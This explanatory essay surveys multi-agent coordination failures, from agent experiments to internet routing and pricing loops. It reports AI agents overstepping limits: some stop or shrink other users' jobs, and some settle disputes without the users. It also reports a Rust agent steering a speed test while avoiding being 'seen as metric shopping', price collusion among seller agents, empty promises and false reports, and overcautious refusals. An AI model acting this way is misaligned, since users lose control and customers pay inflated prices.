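The conflict could not end while all three agents kept both their instructions and their access. Whichever version was running, two agents had a reason to replace it, as in the best-response cycle of matching pennies. A lockout breaks the cycle because the agents that lose access can no longer replace the running version. In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained to one another that their instructions conflicted, and asked a human to decide.

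In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents decided for themselves which version to keep, agreeing to test the versions against each other and choose the fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed measures that looked neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up their users' instructions.

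Two users did not get what they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them. The settlement was still good by the usual tests, because it was stable and all three agents accepted it and knew that the contest was over. But in the commitment life cycle only the creditor can release a debtor, and here the debtors released themselves.

Any settlement would have disappointed at least two users, because the program could run in only one of the three languages. The users might also have chosen by speed test, but they might have cared more about which language their staff could maintain, and the agents had no authority to choose for them. The 98% measures how often Mythos 5 agents stopped fighting, without distinguishing truces that left the decision to a human from those that took it away from the users.

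### Adding a mediator

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* uses a festival dispute to show what a mediator can add. Three agents each spoke for a different community, and the agent that summarised their positions also scored their progress from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as convergence. In half the runs, its prompt also included an instruction to propose compromises, such as moving the performance to make room for part of the midday silence.

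With mediation, scores in all three runs rose quickly within two or three rounds, then passed 8 and stayed mostly between 9 and 10. Without it, one of the three runs occasionally went above 8 between rounds 7 and 10, and the other two stayed near 5. The paper's formal test requires only that the score reach 8 at least once, so the unsteady run would count as a success.

The mediated runs reached 8 more often, but six runs are very little evidence. If mediation made no difference and four of the six runs were going to reach 8 anyway, there would be a one in five chance that those four included all three mediated runs. The mediator also scored the convergence, so it was partly scoring its own proposals. Its scores may be right, but an independent judge would have made the test better.

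A mediator can only make suggestions, which the agents may keep refusing. Giving the mediator the power to impose a programme after round ten would guarantee a decision, but the three communities might not accept it.

### A separate agent for every user

People increasingly send their own agents into spaces they share with others. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They also tested silent teams, whose agents could not message each other. The study covered five recent models and 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, and 74 of the scenarios will form a public benchmark, MAMUBench.

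In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. Their jobs needed more than the budget allowed. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million between them. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
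| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

In larger teams, low scores were associated with late starts, idle agents and, above all, money spent on unfinished work. Suppose two jobs cost 100 tokens each and pay only on completion, and the total budget is 100 tokens. A coordinator can spend the whole budget on one job and finish it. If two agents instead each spend their fair share of 50 tokens on a different job, they finish neither.

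The share of agents that participated fell sharply as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took at least one action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so the average number of active agents rose from about three to about four.

Some agents freed up budget by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a measure of total value rewards behaviour that the owners of those jobs would probably object to.

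Paliskara and colleagues next added a team lead with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version improved the Claude teams' scores at every team size. When told to rank jobs by value, both kinds of lead also beat the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. Although none of these gains is guaranteed, giving the lead sole control does guarantee that users' agents cannot cancel one another's jobs. The lead may still choose the wrong jobs.

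### Merging code

The second setting was a queue for merging code. Four users each wanted a correction added to a shared program before a deadline, but there was too little testing capacity for all four. Teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators delivered 92% and 93%.

The teams had trouble putting the most valuable changes first. When they merged two changes, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. When every agent knew the official priority order and a lead announced which change to drop, teams of both models reached 97% and did better than the coordinator. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priority order alone. These are again improved rates, from five runs of each of three scenarios.

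Anthropic's game-building experiment had no such queue, but the agents' changes could still conflict. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game in a shared repository. The share of proposed changes that reached the main program fell as groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but completed few of them. The agents abandoned many changes that conflicted with one another.

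Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also working on files that other agents had written. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. A high merge rate shows that the shared record settles, but it is weak evidence that the product is good.

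### Messages that arrive too late to matter

The other two settings in *Worse Together* test whether information reaches the agent that needs it. In one, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and each had an agent that could move a routine appointment to make room. A case succeeded if the clinic booked the urgent patient in time and gave the displaced patient a new appointment.

When the facts about a patient came in over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and their coordinator in 85%. Silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of all the cases that both kinds of team handled, compared with 69.5% for teams with messages. The silent teams could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough without messages.

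In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent held every relevant fact by the end. The agents still tended to book the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Missing information was often not the problem here, whereas the hidden-profile groups failed partly because facts stayed private.

Telling agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call removed most of these failures. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators scored 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions. A team with the instructions can therefore beat a coordinator without them, but the runs don't show which would do better if both had them. Agents may still fail to follow the instructions.

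In the last setting, personal assistants shared a food order or a travel booking, and one user had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did. In 94% to 99% of the teams' completed orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request. But it had seen the message by then in only 47% to 67% of cases, because it often placed the order before reading its new messages.

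The agent honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when it had seen the message and in 19% to 36% when it had not. To test whether late reading was the cause, Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had failed:

| Change | Failed Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Failed Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
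| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on items and confirmation by their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row matters because many failed runs succeed on a second try without any help. Blocking orders while messages are unread adds about 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Adding a lead produces no measurable gain.

The block improves the rate and also provides a guarantee. Because the program enforces the block, no agent can place an order before its pending messages have been delivered. This is a safety property that holds for every model. Whether the agent then honours the request depends on the model, so compliance is still measured as a rate and is not guaranteed.

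### Settling at someone else's expense

Agents can also coordinate too well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same cost and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began discussing prices almost immediately and had agreed on a minimum price by round 3. Without any channel, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

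Matching prices can be stable even though a seller could take the whole market by charging slightly less. Suppose three sellers with a cost of 10 all charge 15 and share one sale per round. Each earns 5/3 per round, or about 17 over ten rounds. A seller that drops to 14 earns 4 in that round, but nothing more if the others respond by selling at cost from then on. Cutting the price is profitable only if the others do not react or if few rounds remain. The arrangement benefits all three sellers, but their customers pay 50% more than the product costs the sellers.

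Equal prices do not prove collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs would also end up charging about the same. The two cases differ in how far prices are above cost. Anthropic calls the silent price matching collusion but does not say how far above cost the prices were.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* measured price levels. Three sellers with a cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds and could send one another public messages. The paper counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or the sale price stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five when the prompt recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when it also gave the sellers a patient personality. The difference between none and three suggests that the patient personality may have encouraged collusion, but five runs per prompt are too few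 to be sure.

The paper reports that warnings against collusion are often not enough to prevent it. Removing the private channel did not stop price matching in Anthropic's experiment either, and this result casts doubt on whether doing so even makes collusion less frequent.

A second experiment in *Emergent Risks* shows how hard it can be to judge whether an outcome is harmful. Three agents, A, B and C, shared one processor with 20 hours available at a low price. Each had a job with a 6-hour stage followed by a 4-hour stage, so the cheap hours covered only two complete jobs. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. A moved C to the front in four of six runs and never moved B. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours, leaving B unable to afford its job.

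The paper counts this as a failure because two agents monopolised the cheap hours. But if all three had kept to the queue, their first stages would have used 18 hours, and none of them could have paid for a second stage at the higher price. The alliance completed as many jobs as the cheap hours allowed, to B's disadvantage. Charging \$80 for each favour made monopolies rarer, which is an improvement by the paper's measure, but in the pattern the paper describes, only A finished its job.

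### Promises without the means to keep them

Agents that divide up work must rely on one another's promises. Tang and colleagues studied single agents talking to users, but an empty promise would do at least as much harm in a group, where a second agent may wait for the result.

For the small models without tools, the 45.9% rate of empty promises and false reports depends on the kind of request. Requests taken from real voice commands led to failure in 26% of replies, and requests written for the study in 52%. When users asked a model without tools to remember something for next time, it failed in 82% of cases. The automatic checker that counted the failures raised some false alarms, but after discounting these at the rate human reviewers found, at least 31.5% of replies still failed.

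Tang and colleagues compared three remedies. The first tells the model what it can and cannot do after the conversation. The second adds firm instructions, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fails. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the small models:

| Remedy | Failures with no tools (from 45.9%) | Failures with a scheduler (from 14.8%) | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
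|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add firm instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Firm instructions make models too cautious, so they refuse to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting causes less of this overcaution, but it only makes the reply honest. If a model wrote "I'll remind you at nine" without setting a reminder, the reply will be corrected to "I haven't set a reminder", but the user still won't have one.

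All three remedies improve the rate. The checker comes closest to a guarantee because it uses fixed rules in most cases to determine whether an agent has the tools to keep a promise. But it relies on a language model to find the promises first, and overall it caught 92% of the failures that human reviewers marked.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the frontier model in the study, made a scheduling call in response to the request in 34.8% of replies, compared with 54.8% for the small models. It often asked a question first. The test ended after one reply, so it did not measure whether the model would have set the reminder once the user answered.

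A program could guarantee more by holding back any message that contains a promise until the agent has made the matching tool call. To work every time, the program would need promises in a fixed format that ordinary code can recognise, such as one that lists the debtor, creditor, condition and result of a formal commitment. It would also need to compare the details of the promise with those of the tool call. The checker of Tang and colleagues tests only whether the agent called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

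## Records from deployed systems

The experiments so far used tasks designed by researchers, but groups of agents in everyday use also fail to settle. Internet routing is the best case for comparing theory with practice, because it has both convergence theorems and reports from the engineers who run the networks.

### How networks choose routes

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks that belong to internet providers, companies and universities. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network tells its neighbours which route it uses to reach a destination, and they choose among the routes they hear about. Griffin and Wilfong, in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, reduce the choice to three rules, applied in order:

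1. Take the route with the highest local preference, a number that the network's operators set for their own reasons.
2. If routes tie, take the one that passes through the fewest networks.
3. If they still tie, take the one whose next network has the lowest number.

Routes would always settle if every network took the shortest one. But local preference lets a network choose a longer route, and operators set their preferences without consulting one another.

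Griffin and Wilfong's example BAD GADGET shows what can go wrong. Networks 1, 2 and 3 are linked to one another, and each also has a direct link to the destination, network 0. Network 1 would rather go through network 3, network 2 through network 1, and network 3 through network 2, but only if that neighbour is using its own direct link. Otherwise each uses its direct link. Suppose they take turns and always have up-to-date information:

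| Turn | Network acting | Route of 1 | Route of 2 | Route of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | 1 | through 3 | direct | direct |
| 2 | 2 | through 3 | direct | direct |
| 3 | 3 | through 3 | direct | through 2 |
| 4 | 1 | direct | direct | through 2 |
| 5 | 2 | direct | through 1 | through 2 |
| 6 | 3 | direct | through 1 | direct |
| 7 | 1 | through 3 | through 1 | direct |
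| 8 | 2 | through 3 | direct | direct |

After turn 8 the routes are the same as after turn 2, and network 3 again acts next, so turns 3 to 8 repeat forever.

Changing the update schedule does not help, because the group has no stable state. In such a state, each network would use its direct link exactly when its preferred neighbour did not. Direct and indirect routes would then have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks. As in the game of matching pennies, at least one participant can always do better by switching.

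Like the robots in the corridor, two networks that each prefer to go through the other can switch back and forth forever if they always act at the same time, but they settle as soon as one acts alone. One network then uses its direct link, and the other goes through that network.

A conflict can also stay hidden until a link fails. In another of Griffin and Wilfong's examples, three networks reach a popular website through a fast fourth network, and each has set a preference for a backup route. The routes are stable unless the fast network loses its link to the website, in which case the backup preferences take effect and form BAD GADGET.

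### Ruling out a ring of preferences

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, call this kind of conflict a dispute wheel. Each network on the wheel has its own route, but ranks it no higher than going around the wheel to the next network and following that network's route. They prove that without a dispute wheel there is exactly one stable set of routes. The networks reach it under every fair schedule and still settle if any links fail. Some groups with a dispute wheel also settle, so the absence of a wheel is sufficient but not necessary.

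The theorem also explains why choosing routes by cost is safe. Let $c_{ij}$ be the positive cost of the link from network $i$ to network $j$. If the networks in BAD GADGET never preferred a more expensive route, their preferences would require

$$c_{13}+c_{30} \le c_{10}, \qquad c_{21}+c_{10} \le c_{20}, \qquad c_{32}+c_{20} \le c_{30}.$$

Adding these and cancelling the direct links gives $c_{13}+c_{21}+c_{32} \le 0$, which is impossible when every cost is positive.

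Operators could in principle publish their preferences and let a program look for conflicts. But many keep their preferences private, and deciding whether a stable set of routes exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, instead looked for rules that each network could follow without knowing the others' preferences. They started from the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while two peers exchange their customers' traffic free of charge. Routes always settle under three conditions:

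- Every network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers and providers.
- A network passes on routes it learned from a peer or provider only to its customers.
- No network is its own provider, directly or through a chain of other networks.

The proof works up the hierarchy from customers to providers, then back down. The network that owns the destination has no route to choose. A network with a route through a customer prefers it to any route from a peer or provider, so its choice becomes final once its customers' choices are final. This order has no cycles because no network is its own provider, even indirectly. The remaining networks must use a peer or a provider. Their peers offer them only customer routes, which are already final, so these networks settle from the top of the hierarchy down, each after its providers.

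In BAD GADGET, suppose network 0 is a customer of the other three. Network 1 may then prefer to go through network 3 only if network 3 is also its customer. For all three preferences to be allowed, network 3 would have to be a customer of 1, network 1 of 2, and network 2 of 3, so each would indirectly be its own provider. At least one must therefore prefer its direct link. If network 3 does, network 1 goes through it, network 2 uses its direct link, and the cycle ends.

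Networks have a financial reason to meet the first condition, because they don't pay their customers to carry traffic. Gao and Rexford suggested that this ordinary business practice might explain why nobody had yet seen the internet's routes diverge. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* also suggests that the conditions may explain why routing is generally stable, but it points out that providers may want to break the first condition to offer different neighbours different routes. BGP does not enforce any of the three conditions.

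### An oscillation that operators did see

Griffin and Wilfong knew of no case in which conflicting preferences had made real routes oscillate. Engineers did find persistent oscillation inside single networks, but it had a different cause. McPherson, Gill and colleagues describe how it happens in *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (2002).

In a large network, some routers act as reflectors to reduce the number of messages. They collect routes from the routers around them and pass on only the best. A neighbouring network that connects in several places can give each route a number to show which entrance it prefers, with lower numbers preferred. Routers usually compare these numbers only between routes from the same neighbour, and otherwise choose the nearest exit.

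In one of the paper's examples, reflector 1 learns routes X and Y from its own routers, and reflector 2 learns route Z:

| Route | Neighbouring network | Neighbour's number | Distance from reflector 1 | Distance from reflector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Y | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 0 | 13 | 12 |

Y beats X because it is nearer, Z beats Y because of the neighbour's number, and X beats Z because it is nearer. The reflectors then go round in a loop:

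1. Reflector 1 compares X and Y and announces Y.
2. Reflector 2 compares Y and Z and announces Z.
3. Reflector 1 now has all three routes. Z eliminates Y, and X is nearer than Z, so it announces X instead of Y.
4. Reflector 2 compares X and Z, chooses X, and withdraws Z.
5. Reflector 1 is left with X and Y and announces Y again.

If both reflectors could see all three routes, both would choose X and stop switching. Walton, Retana and colleagues (2016) fix the problem this way in *Solutions for BGP Persistent Route Oscillation*, by having routers advertise additional routes as well as their best one. Before that, operators could avoid this loop by making the links between reflectors count as longer than the links around each reflector. Reflector 2 would then keep Z, and reflector 1 would stay on X.

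The Gao-Rexford theorem does not rule out this loop, because it assumes that routers compare the numbers on routes from all neighbours. Gao and Rexford noted that no general solution was known when routers compare the numbers only on routes from the same neighbour.

In March 2002, an engineer on a mailing list for network operators suspected persistent route oscillation in a network whose routing table was changing about 1,000 times a minute. McPherson (2002) replied, in *Survey on IBGP persistent route oscillation problem*, that he knew of "more than a few" cases and would bet that other operators would find the problem if they looked.

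### A book for 23 million dollars

Programs that set prices can also form a loop. The biologist Michael Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a colleague went to Amazon in 2011 to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at \$35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost \$1,730,045.91.

Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were setting their prices from each other's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the two rules: profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, and bordeebook charged about 127% of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's more exact figure for the second ratio, 1.270589. Each time both sellers updated, their prices therefore rose by a factor of

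$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268.$$

At that rate, a \$35 book costs more than a million dollars after 44 cycles. The price peaked at \$23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and stepped in.

When Eisen's colleague found the book, bordeebook's copy must have cost about \$2.2 million. Ten cycles multiply that price by 10.78, giving \$23.7 million, the reported peak. This close match is strong evidence that the two rules caused the rise.

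In general, if each seller in a loop multiplies the previous seller's price by a fixed factor, one full cycle multiplies every price by the product of the factors. The movement dies out only if

$$a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n < 1.$$

Prices stay constant after the first cycle if the product is exactly 1, and grow without limit if it is above 1. The first seller's rule of slightly undercutting a rival would be harmless if the rival's price were fixed.

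If each seller only multiplies the other's price, a product below 1 makes both prices converge to zero. If both sellers charged 99.83% of each other's price, the price would halve about every 204 cycles. Sellers need rules that settle at a sensible price, and they can get them by including their costs. If the second seller charged \$10 plus 80% of the first seller's price, while the first still charged 99.83% of the second's, the product would be about 0.80 and the prices would settle at \$49.58 and \$49.66 wherever they started. A maximum price would also have stopped the rise, but the book would then have stayed at that price.

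### Taxis that honked at one another

Waymo parks some of its driverless taxis in a San Francisco car park between rides. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) reported that people living next door began to hear the taxis honking at one another at all hours in the summer of 2024. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* traces the noise to a safety feature that sounds a taxi's horn when another vehicle reverses towards it. With many taxis manoeuvring in the same car park, the feature set off chain reactions of honking.

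The horn makes sense as a warning to a human driver, who can hear it and brake, but in the car park the other vehicle was usually another empty taxi. A test in which a human driver reversed towards a single taxi would have shown the feature working as intended.

Waymo changed its software to stop its cars from honking. The honking began on 28 July and continued after at least two updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

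### Teams of language models that repeat themselves

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), known as the MAST study, is a widely used record of LLM agent failures. It draws on more than 1,600 traces, which are step-by-step records of runs, from seven frameworks for building teams of agents, and sorts the failures into 14 types. Depending on the framework, 41% to 87% of runs failed. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises the study's results.

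Several types concern whether a group settles and whether it knows that it has finished:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| Checking the result wrongly | 9.1% |
| Checking the result incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares of all 14 failure types add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures, not of the runs. Repeated steps, missed endings and early stops make up about a third of the failures. A limit on rounds would cut short repeated steps and missed endings, but it might cause more early stops.

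Meiklejohn thinks better prompts can reduce how often agents repeat steps or fail to recognise that a task is finished. Ordinary code could do more than prompts to limit exact repetition, since it can compare each step with earlier ones and stop the run. Recognising that a task is finished is harder unless the task comes with a test.

The models in MAST date from 2025 or earlier and are far behind those of late 2026, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. Its list of failure types is still useful, because a stronger model can also repeat a step or stop too early.

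### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a group of agents far larger than any in the experiments solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can.

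The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so they did a lot of work between messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports the same scale and an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

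This seems to contradict the experiments in which groups of 100 agents failed to agree on a 0 or a 1. But those agents all had to hold the same value, whereas a group searching for a proof needs only one member to find it. Suppose each of 10,000 agents works independently and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof. At least one then succeeds with probability

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{10000} \approx 0.86.$$

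Only about two of the 10,000 agents would have the answer, so a majority vote would almost certainly miss it. With a reliable way to check proofs, one agent with a correct proof is enough, whatever the others answer.

A checkable goal also makes it easier to know when to stop. The question "Has anybody found a valid proof?" is monotonic in the sense of the CALM theorem, because no later report from another agent can make a valid proof invalid. The agents that built a fantasy game had no such test, so they could keep merging changes without knowing whether the game was getting better.

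It is less clear how much checking helped during the search. The Lean version came after the agents had found their proof, so it confirmed the result but did not guide the search. Agents can check an argument line by line without Lean, and this probably helped. However, OpenAI does not describe how the group recognised that its proof was complete.

The agents also had human help. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that this smoothness can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model and used the company's Codex software to combine the groups' best ideas into new prompts. The successful group received such guidance. OpenAI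 reports no comparison with one agent working alone, or with 10,000 agents that could not communicate, so the contribution of teamwork is unknown.

Even a perfect check establishes only the statement it checks. Quanta Magazine points out that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. A group can therefore have a correct proof and know that it has finished while mathematicians still argue about whether the proof answered the question they cared about.

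### Counts and causes

Incident reports cannot give a failure rate unless someone also counts the runs that went well. Ten known loops might come from a thousand runs or from ten million. McPherson's "more than a few" cases don't show what share of networks oscillated. The incidents people hear about are also unusual. A book priced at \$23 million makes the news, but a loop that multiplies a price by 1.0001 each cycle needs more than 6,900 cycles to double it, and customers might take the increase for ordinary inflation.

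Reports of successes also don't show how often agents succeed. OpenAI set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, then moved agents off the rest once Navier–Stokes looked promising. The attempts it cut short were neither successes nor failures, so the record doesn't give a success rate. The MAST study counted its runs, but its rates apply only to the systems and tasks the researchers chose.

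Finding the cause of a failure is often harder than noticing it. Griffin and Wilfong point out that routes that keep changing because of conflicting preferences look the same as those that keep changing because of a faulty router. A common remedy is to temporarily ignore routes that change too often, but this only slows down the changes caused by conflicting preferences. An operator who saw fewer changes might wrongly conclude that the conflict was gone.

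Comparisons between systems can also mislead. In MAST, the frameworks with explicit checking agents failed less often, but they differed from the others in many other ways. When the researchers added a check of the overall goal, results improved by 15.6%. This is better evidence that checking helps, because it comes from a deliberate change rather than a comparison of different systems.

Later researchers caused failures on purpose. Meiklejohn describes *MAS-FIRE* (2026), which put 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems. When one agent was told to accept another's instructions unconditionally, systems using GPT-5 got a robustness score of 6.3%, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Meiklejohn attributes this to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. Designs in which agents revised their work repeatedly withstood faults much better than those in which each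 agent passed its work to the next. Because the researchers decided when each fault occurred, they could trace failures to particular faults but could not measure how often those faults arise in ordinary use.
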